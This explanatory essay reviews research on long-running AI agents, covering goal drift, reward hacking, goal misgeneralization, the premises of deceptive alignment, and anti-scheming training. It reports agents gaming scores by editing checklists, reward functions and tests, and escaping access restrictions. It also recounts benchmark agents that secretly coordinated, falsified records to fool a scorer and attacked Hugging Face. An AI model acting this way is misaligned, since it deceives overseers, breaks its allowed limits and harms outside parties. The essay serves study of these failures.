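Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pressured it toward the other goal but never instructed it to change. The drift score was the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks in an undisturbed run minus the share under pressure, so shares of 80% and 60% would give a score of 0.2.

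When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was lower emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a portfolio manager might take repeated stakeholder complaints as a sign of what the firm wants. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports the same difficulty in its field, where testers have no standard way to tell drift from acceptable changes, such as setting new priorities after an intelligence update.

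In a harder version of the simulation, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to its original one. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even in runs where it had pursued the temporary goal for 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only drift was a slight failure to sell old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps.

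To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token, keeping the context the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone does not explain it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. The agents did worse when the context contained more random text, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier turns. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. But it agrees with Kwon and colleagues' finding that a model's earlier attempts become more probable just because they are in the context.

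An agent can also trade correctly by copying its early trades, if those were right and nothing requires a change. A long test that never requires a change may therefore make the agent look more reliable than it is.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When explicitly told to maximize profit, all of the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Claude and Gemini in their thinking modes usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

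This shows that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay frozen. Qwen3-235B had the same weights and instructions in both conditions, and its behaviour changed because the record in its context was different. The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most models recovered even after taking over a drifted record.

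Menon and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which the system prompt gave one goal and a user message gave the opposite one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to follow it, although it had been among the models most prone to drift in the long simulations. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had often resisted drift better than Qwen. An operator who used this test to choose a model for long tasks could therefore easily choose badly.

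Some failures in long runs are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context filling up. An average over many runs would hide them, and so would a small number of long tests.

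None of these experiments tested for an objective inside a model. Arike and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to behaviour. In their simulation, the agent's behavioural objective drifts, and an agent that merely copies its own record could drift in the same way. The agent has still invested in the wrong stocks even if the internal-objective claim is false and it has not acquired a new goal of its own.

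### OpenAI's account of a long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes problems with a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on outside access, then submitted on GitHub. A test that ended after 50 minutes would therefore have recorded no breach. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

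OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The company concluded that tests should match real use in run length as well as in the kind of work. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because individually acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve.

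OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but it made that statement before its August report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The post is good evidence that short tests missed serious problems. But it doesn't report how many runs there were, how often incidents occurred, or how early and late steps compared. The model may have become more likely to break rules as its context grew, or it may just have taken many more steps than its predecessors. The remark about forgotten instructions suggests the first explanation, while the hour-long search for a way out is consistent with either.

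The risk does not depend on whether OpenAI is right to describe the model as working "to achieve its goals". Even without goals, a policy that tries something different after each failed attempt would eventually find a gap.

### Capability tests in familiar and unfamiliar environments

Meta-learning is a reason to doubt tests of what an agent can do. If an agent's skill at figuring out how an environment works carries over to environments outside its training, the agent may do badly on its first attempt at a new task and well on its fifth. A developer who tested it only on familiar tasks, or gave it only one attempt at each new one, would underestimate it.

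The conclusion requires both the meta-learning claim and some degree of transfer, which the claim does not guarantee. The agent that learned to follow slips of paper in boxes has learned to adapt, but it could not adapt if the slips were missing.

Measured transfer is real but narrow. ORBIT's training on five games improved play in two others, and LaMer's helped with new types of household chore. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer to longer runs of the same kind of task. The researchers collected records of a model's attempts at programming-contest problems, with at most three attempts per record, and cut them into partial records. They then trained models with 8 billion weights to write only the next program, and rewarded them for the share of hidden tests that program passed. The reward therefore directly favoured making good use of the earlier attempts and error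 reports.

On new problems, the Chen model, which is based on Qwen3, solved 26.8% at its first attempt, 34.9% after three revisions and 38.5% after eight, so it kept improving well past the length of its training records. Another group trained two versions of Qwen3 with other methods. These solved slightly more at the first attempt, 28.4% and 29.1%, but only 30.5% and 33.1% after three revisions. The Chen model therefore ranked last of the three on first attempts but first after three revisions. This shows how much a ranking can depend on the number of attempts, but not which method is better, because the groups used different training data and set-ups.

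This evidence comes only from programming and from small, text-based games and chores. It supports giving agents repeated attempts and some unfamiliar environments in capability tests, but not a general prediction that an agent trained on software will quickly master, say, laboratory work or company finance. Transfer can also be negative, as it was for Mastermind after ordinary RL on other games.

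If the ability to adapt came entirely from pre-training, single-attempt tests would still underestimate agents that improve with feedback. But there would be less reason to expect further RL on more environments to make the underestimate larger.

### Raising a faulty score in the context

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing better at the task that the score is supposed to measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple sign of it. If Ĵ is the average of the faulty score and J is the average true quality, then between an earlier and a later stage

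Ĵ(later) > Ĵ(earlier) and J(later) < J(earlier)

True quality does not always fall. In one case that Wahi describes, a judge model approved the reasoning in 23.1% of answers under the old prompt and 80.0% under a new one. Approval rose because the new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

An agent can do something similar within a single context. If it sees a faulty score and adjusts its work to raise that score, the work may get worse while the agent's weights stay fixed. For numerical scores, this argument depends on the middle version of the RL-algorithm claim, in which the values of the rewards affect behaviour. The experiments with reversed rewards showed that this effect can be weak. But feedback often also contains words or expected outputs, and then the adaptation claim is enough.

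In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 revise each of 23 college application essays five times, using comments and scores from a second copy that acted as judge. Human annotators graded the same essays with the same instructions. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores improved in the later rounds.

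As a control, Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade the essays without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the revised essays had exploited a fixed flaw in GPT-3.5's grading, the grader without that context should have overrated them too, so the inflated scores must have depended largely on the judge's context. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a score can become unreliable within a context, but weaker evidence that the writer learned to exploit it.

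*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) came closer to showing exploitation. In one task, the model could get a high score only by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed the model its low reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again in the same context, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs. Other models did so in up to 97% of runs.

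More attempts alone cannot explain the 2%. With no cases in 10,000 attempts, the true rate is very probably below 0.03%, so even ten independent attempts would produce a case at most 0.3% of the time. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the model also received a request to reflect on how it could do better. A control with the same request and an uninformative score would separate the effect of the reward from that of the request.

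For more recent models, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who added false tests to programming problems. They swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that a correct program would fail them, and kept the hidden tests correct. After each attempt, the model was shown one failed test. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models all solved fewer problems after this feedback than on their first attempt. Claude's results got worse with each round, although they kept improving on the original problems. GPT-5 tended to follow a false test and then go back when it was shown a correct one.

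Most models rarely wrote a special case just to pass the false test. More often they concluded that they had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. "Hacking" is a harsh word for this, because a failed test is normally good evidence of a mistake, and a human programmer might also have trusted it. The result is much the same for safety, because optimizing for the visible score still turned a correct program into one that no longer did the task.

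RL made the problem worse. After training with ordinary single-attempt RL and then with COBALT, the number of hacks rose from 61 to 196 in one small model and from 229 to 855 in another. Final accuracy on unaltered problems rose by only about half in the first model and a fifth in the second, so the increases are too large to be explained by the models having more correct programs to spoil. In the second model, the number of special cases written for particular tests rose from 73 to 435.

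The researchers reduced the effect by including false test results in the training, which lowered the totals to 119 and 85. The second model then did slightly worse on a separate set of normal problems, apparently because it had become too cautious about feedback.

If a model runs no RL algorithm, we have less reason to expect it to try to increase every number that appears in its context. The programming results would still hold, because they require only that the model treat the test report as accurate.

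### Hacking learned during training

RL can also train a hack into a model's weights. If a faulty score determines the reward, training strengthens whatever behavior raised that score, and the model may repeat that behavior in a new context where it sees no score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes hacking during training from hacking during use.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, before and after RL for reasoning, in eight settings with a loophole. In one setting, the model had to summarize several files, one of which was empty, and the grading program checked only the format. Inventing a summary for the empty file counted as exploiting the loophole. RL raised the average exploitation rate in every pair, with relative increases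 of 32% to 170%. The relative increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

These increases show that training matters, but they don't show that training rewarded the same exploits. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, RL may have taught a general style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to find. Some earlier models were also too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. In two of the three coding settings, the models received test results between attempts, so part of the rise may have come from a stronger response to feedback in the context.

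An experimenter could separate these effects by measuring how often a model hacks with and without a faulty score in its context, both before and after RL. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | First attempt, no score shown | After several attempts with the faulty score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1% | 15% |
| After RL | 4% | 40% |

In the first column, RL adds 3 percentage points of hacking that needs no score in the context. In the first row, the context adds 14 points without any RL. After RL the context adds 36 points, so training has increased the response to the score by 22 points:

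(40 − 4) − (15 − 1) = 22

In this example, the main effect of RL is to strengthen in-context hacking. An experimenter who saw only the rise from 15% to 40% in the second column might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized a trick. The comparison of models under false test feedback has this limitation, because it did not measure how often they hacked without it.

Further controls would make the result easier to interpret. Training a copy on the same tasks with a sound score would show whether the faulty reward mattered, or only RL in general. The experimenter could also reverse the flaw partway through a session, so that the score first favours long answers and then short ones. A model that hacks in context should begin to shorten its answers, while a model with a trained habit should keep writing long ones. A third test, similar to the takeovers in the trading simulation, is to exchange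 the models' histories. If the model from before RL starts to hack when it is given the later model's record, the record can produce the behaviour without the new weights.

A trick that a model discovers in one session can enter its weights through training. McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts at a series of such tasks. When the model had found these attempts by reflecting on its rewards in context, in two of three series it later sometimes edited its own reward function on its first attempt at a new task. It never did this when the training attempts came from single tries. The cases were very rare and the experiment was small.

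Hiding the score or starting a new session should stop hacking that depends on the context, but a habit in the weights requires further training or outside controls. A new session is not enough if the agent keeps notes, because a trick recorded in a shared file can spread to every session that reads it. Wahi points out that people can at least inspect such a file and restore an earlier version, although a harmless-looking line may have effects that are hard to predict.

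## Inner misalignment and scheming: what each argument needs

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the score it was trained on had no flaw. If two things always occur together in training and the designers want only one of them, a high score does not show which one the agent has learned to bring about. If such an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

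Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Going to a door and going to something red earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to a door, go to a red object or wander. Going to the red object would be goal misgeneralization, while wandering would be a loss of skill.

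### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the effect in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

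Counting collected coins understates the effect, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end still got it in 59.1% of the levels where its position was random, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping up and down while the coin lay to its left.

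More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But in both cases the designers already knew that the coin had always been at the end of the level, so they knew what to vary.

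These failures do not require a search inside the network. The agents of Langosco and colleagues were feedforward networks, which carry no activations over from one step to the next, so they could not adapt to anything that had happened earlier in a level. Not even the adaptation claim was true of them. A rule such as "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain most of what they did. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. (The agents in the original study missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it may have influenced them a little.)

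Training produced an internal score, but the agent acted against it. The method trains a "critic" to predict future reward and uses its predictions to improve the policy. In CoinRun, the critic scored positions near the end wall highest, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, past the positions with the highest scores.

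Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their formal definition depends only on behaviour. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over the paths τ that it takes there,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The other term is the path's probability if a device is following some fixed policy, averaged over many possible policies. In a small grid world, the test counted a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position as an agent, but not one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The test cannot show what computation produced the path.

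### What inner misalignment adds

Hubinger and colleagues divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. In this sense, a model without a mesa-objective cannot be inner-misaligned, however badly its behaviour generalizes. (Langosco and colleagues point out that the two ideas may merge if one defines mesa-optimization broadly enough.)

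The difference affects what an agent can do in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose the agent from the red-door mazes sees a red object behind a kind of gate it has never encountered. If it only has a habit of walking toward red things, it will push against the gate, but if it searches for ways to reach them, it may work out how to open it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more robustly when conditions change, because it computes its actions from that objective. Their argument therefore implies more inventive failures than those in CoinRun, but only in models for which the internal-objective claim is true.

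They also doubt that varied training can always remove a wrong objective. Suppose training finds objectives more easily when they take fewer bits to write down. If the intended objective takes 20 bits, up to 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, other objectives are shorter, and for each of them training has to include a situation in which pursuing it would lose reward. One situation can count against many objectives, however. If each new kind of situation ruled out half of those that remained, about 20 kinds would be enough, though the designers would still have to think of them.

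Even perfectly varied training might not prevent inner misalignment, because a model could learn facts about its situation, including what the base objective rewards, and still keep a different objective.

### Deceptive alignment, premise by premise

Hubinger and colleagues call this possibility deceptive alignment. It is the best-known form of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training or testing to advance a hidden goal that its developers do not share.

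Their example is a robot on a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B during training, training will replace its objective and it will go to A from then on, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it will keep its objective and can reach B in the other three. A robot that knows all this will therefore go to A twice and then to B three times.

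The argument assumes that the robot is a mesa-optimizer and that its objective differs from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues add three conditions:

- The objective extends across weight updates. A robot that cared only about the current episode would go to B at once.
- The model knows that training selects it for some base objective, and has some idea what that is. Otherwise it would see no reason to hold back.
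- The model expects the threat of modification to end. If training covered all five episodes, the robot could reach B only once whatever it did, and waiting would gain it nothing.

How much the robot cares about later episodes also matters. Suppose it gives each episode δ times the weight of the one before. Going to B at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth

δ² + δ³ + δ⁴

If δ is 0.9, waiting is worth about 2.2, so the robot waits. If δ is 0.5, waiting is worth only about 0.44, so the robot goes straight to B. Waiting and going straight to B are worth the same when δ is about 0.68.

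Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that the conditions are likely to hold. They were unsure when training would favour an objective that extends across weight updates, but thought it most plausible where actions in one episode have lasting effects on later ones. A model could learn about its training from its input, for example if it reads about current AI to forecast technology share prices. Language models probably meet this condition most easily, since their pre-training text discusses training at length. A model that wrongly expects the threat to end could behave in the same way as one that expects it correctly.

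In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith restates the argument in terms of the episode, which he defines as the period over which training directly pushes the model to optimize. A schemer has to understand that it is a model in training and have goals for what happens after the episode ends. It also has to believe that earning reward now will give it, or other AIs, more power to serve those goals later.

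An episode in Carlsmith's sense may be longer than what designers call an episode. In LaMer, an action also earns credit for success in later attempts, so the whole series of attempts is one episode. A model that sacrifices its first attempt to do better on its third has therefore not acquired a goal that extends beyond the episode.

The belief that reward brings later power usually depends on what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model that optimizes for reward in training will end up with goals it still wants promoted, and a model that does not will be less satisfied with the result. The training step that Golubev and colleagues used gives this some support, since it does not change the weights when every attempt in a group succeeds. But when some attempts in a group fail, the successful ones also lead to weight changes, which could alter the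 model's goals. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis very suitable for experiments. In 2023, he knew of no case of scheming that had arisen naturally.

| Premise of the argument | Which of the four claims it uses |
|---|---|
| The model chooses by an objective inside it | The internal-objective claim |
| The objective differs from the base objective | None |
| The objective reaches beyond the episode | None |
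| The model understands its training | None, though adaptation can supply the knowledge |
| The model expects the threat of modification to end | None |
| Good behaviour now protects the objective | None |

A schemer also has to notice when the threat has gone and then act differently. This requires adaptation, but only in the broad sense in which almost every language model adapts.

The argument for scheming doesn't depend on the meta-learning claim or the RL-algorithm claim. A planner could scheme without learning anything new in its context if its weights already contained a long-term goal and an accurate account of its training. And an agent trained with ORBIT could master one unfamiliar game after another without caring about anything after the last episode. If Sharkey is right that inner RL tends to lead to planning, an internal objective is more likely, but we still wouldn't know what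 that objective is or how far into the future it extends.

### Whether long training episodes supply long-term goals

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, agreed in a June 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But he said nobody is going to run RL on attempts that last a year, and put the limit at "a week or a month at most". In his summary, the host, Wiblin, shortens this to "a week at most" and gives Shah's natural prediction as models that grab short-term reward, not models with the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. Shah does not expect this danger by default, but he still finds it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

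Short episodes might work against long-term goals. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for seven days, and its reward is the cash it holds at the end. On the sixth day, it can buy stock that will sell on the ninth. An agent that wants the shop to prosper for years will buy the stock, finish the week with less cash and get a lower reward than an agent that wants cash this week and doesn't buy it. Training penalizes the long-term goal whenever such a choice comes up.

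One reply is that episodes may get longer. OpenAI's July 2026 post on long-running models describes actions that may unfold over hours, days or even weeks when the model is in use. The post doesn't describe the length of training episodes, but a company that wants such a model has a reason to lengthen those too. Longer episodes would reward planning further ahead, though still not for anything after the episode ends. Even a model whose goals end with the episode may pretend to be harmless so that people don't shut it down partway through. Carlsmith notes that over a long episode this can closely resemble scheming.

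Another reply is that a long-term goal could result from goal misgeneralization. Most decisions that help the shop this week also help it next year, just as running to the right usually led to the coin. If the training rarely includes a choice like the stock purchase, a model would earn nearly the same reward with a short-term or a long-term goal, and the length of the episode does not determine which one it learns. Pre-training has also exposed language models to many descriptions of people with long-term plans. Developers may also want agents that care about distant results, because some customers will ask for them.

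The penalty in the shop example also works only on models that reveal their goal. A model that wanted lasting success and understood its training could decline the stock to avoid being changed. Shah's prediction is therefore more likely to hold if RL removes long-term goals before models understand how training works. That order is less certain for language models, because they may learn about training during pre-training, before any RL. But the reply also requires the long-term goal to be present early, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

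### Models that seek reward itself

Shah's prediction resembles what Carlsmith calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker, a model that values doing well by some part of the process that assigns its reward. Such a model needs an internal objective and some understanding of how the reward works. It does not need a long-term goal or an expectation that training will end, so it requires fewer premises than a schemer. It would also look well behaved whenever good behaviour earned more reward.

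Carlsmith thinks it is natural to favour the hypothesis that training produces goals close to reward, because such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour throughout training. A goal such as satisfying curiosity sometimes leads to less reward, so training can penalize it. But he accepts that RL does not determine which objective, if any, the model acquires. "Reward" is also ambiguous, since the goal might concern a sensor reading, a person's opinion or a number in a database, and these could lead to quite different behaviour.

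Carlsmith uses the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold objects in training and the model cannot interfere with the count, several goals produce the same behaviour. The table shows how these goals could lead to different behaviour when those conditions don't hold.

| Situation | Wants gold coins | Wants anything gold | Wants reward this episode | Schemer |
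|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gold cupcake is easier to reach than a coin | Takes the coin | Takes the cupcake | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Editing the coin count would earn more reward | Collects coins | Collects gold things | Edits the count | Edits the count if it seems safe |
| The model knows that nobody will score the episode | Collects coins | Collects gold things | Has no reason to collect anything | Pursues its own goal if it seems safe |

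A reward-seeker should be easier to expose than a schemer, because developers could offer it more reward for revealing what it would do unobserved. A schemer would still have a reason to keep pretending. Models may also have mixed motives, like an employee who enjoys good performance reviews and also needs the money.

Højmark and colleagues found a growing preference for what graders supposedly like, which is evidence of reward-seeking behaviour. This evidence cannot distinguish between the two right-hand columns of the table, because a schemer would also have chosen the graders' style.

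### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of whether developers can train scheming away. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) is one researcher's account of the study. Since current models did not pursue coherent long-term plans, the researchers instead measured covert actions, such as lying or strategically leaving out important information. Most test scenarios were short, perhaps five to ten steps.

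The researchers started with o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models already in public use. They wrote a short set of principles against lying and deception and put it in the models' context during practice tasks. They kept the attempts in which the model behaved well and cited the principles in its reasoning. They trained the models on these attempts with the principles removed from the context, then used RL, scoring only the models' actions.

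In the main practice tasks, a model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse and say why. Other tasks looked almost the same but had an honest solution, which prevented the models from learning to refuse everything. The researchers then tested the models in 26 environments, covering behaviors such as sabotage, deliberate underperformance and false reports.

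Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers counted only cases where the chain of thought clearly showed an intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the figures. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the principles or cited them and lied anyway. Occasionally a model invented a principle that required it to lie.

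The models may have improved on new kinds of task because they learned to be honest, or because they learned to be honest only when they suspect a test. After the training, both models said in about 5% of cases that they were being tested for alignment or honesty. For o3, this was an increase from about 2%.

This stated suspicion could explain only about 5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's covert actions fell, even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test. This rough estimate assumes that the researchers measured stated suspicion and covert actions on comparable tasks. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Ordinary RL can have a larger effect on stated suspicion than this training did. In a separate OpenAI model with no safety training, stated suspicion rose from 2% early in a large RL run to 20.6% late in it.

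The chain of thought was often hard to interpret. Even before the new training, o3 filled its reasoning with odd uses of words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow", and sometimes its final action did not clearly follow from the reasoning. The study also tested only models that nobody had told or trained to resist, and a model trying to keep a hidden goal would be a harder case.

The 0.4% therefore measures how often o3 acted covertly in tests like these, not the probability that it has a hidden objective. Behaviour is evidence against an objective if that objective would have led to a different choice. A more informative test would keep the task the same and change whether the model believes it is being watched. If it lied more when it believed it was unobserved, it could not simply be honest on principle. It could still be either a reward-seeker or a schemer, so a further test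 would have to change whether good behaviour now could benefit it after the episode.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

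In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to the benchmark's creators, 30% to 40% of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. Many agents decided that their task was impossible and looked for ways to cheat.

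The agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on the benchmark, which led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting their flags.

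Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify these motives and did not have time to check the results closely. They warn that it made mistakes elsewhere in the analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It also reported only motives that the agents put into words.

The incident strongly supports the adaptation claim. The agents were under evaluation, so their weights presumably stayed fixed, but they changed their behaviour after reading one another's messages. After one agent confirmed an early success against Hugging Face, the share of the message board's active agents that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents also adopted conventions newly invented on the board, such as personal inboxes, and spent several days on work guided by a false belief about the scorer that they had taken from a paper. There was no control group, but such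 sudden changes are hard to explain without the messages.

The investigation provides much less evidence about the meta-learning claim, because it did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, and one researcher noted that some training had taught agents to collaborate. Either could have strengthened the habit of reading and helping. But some kinds of RL would discourage helping. In Golubev and colleagues' method, when three of ten attempts in a group succeed, each successful agent has an advantage of about +1.53. If one of those agents' messages help five more attempts succeed, its advantage falls to +0.5. Comparing versions of the model from before and after the relevant training would provide much better evidence than guessing which method OpenAI used.

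The RL-algorithm claim has little support. An agent stopped running after it submitted its answer, so it could not see its score and repeat whatever had raised it. The agents did learn from other results. When one of them tried a risky experiment and never returned, the others concluded that it had shut itself down permanently and warned everyone not to try the same thing. An RL algorithm would also make an action less likely after a bad outcome, but these agents were responding to a description of what had happened to another agent, which is more like the Django agent reading an error message.

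The chains of thought give some support to the internal-objective claim. One agent considered tampering with the scoring process. It estimated the risk of ruining its own result at more than 10%, and later perhaps more than 20%, and the chance that tampering would help at under 5%, then dropped the plan. The agent compared options against a criterion, so the claim may well be true of the agent as a whole, even if it is not true of the network alone. But nobody edited the chain of thought to test whether the decision would change.

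The objective the agents were pursuing is also unclear. A desire to pass the test explains much of their behaviour, and a reward-seeker would be expected to have that desire. But some agents risked their own results on experiments to get information for others, which a model that cared only about its own reward would not do. One agent agreed to end its run early for such an experiment, even though it had a large budget left. Other agents had urged it to, and it had decided that its own chances were perhaps already near zero. It may have wanted to help the group, followed the latest request in its context, or thought it had nothing left to lose.

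Agents also passed on notes and left scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. Scheming requires a goal that reaches beyond the episode. This behavior may not show such a goal, although it appears to, because the agents they were helping belonged to the same set of experiments. If earlier training had rewarded agents as a group, the group's entire run would count as one episode in Carlsmith's sense, and helping the others would be an ordinary way to earn reward.

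Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, and one justified continuing partly with the words "peers doing it". The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, and they developed ways to falsify their own records to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about hiding from people, and they did not list protecting a goal from later training among the agents' motives. Their searches could have missed a few cases, and a capable schemer might avoid writing such a motive down. But the motives the agents did write down, such as passing the test and helping other agents, were enough to lead hundreds of them into an attack on an outside company.
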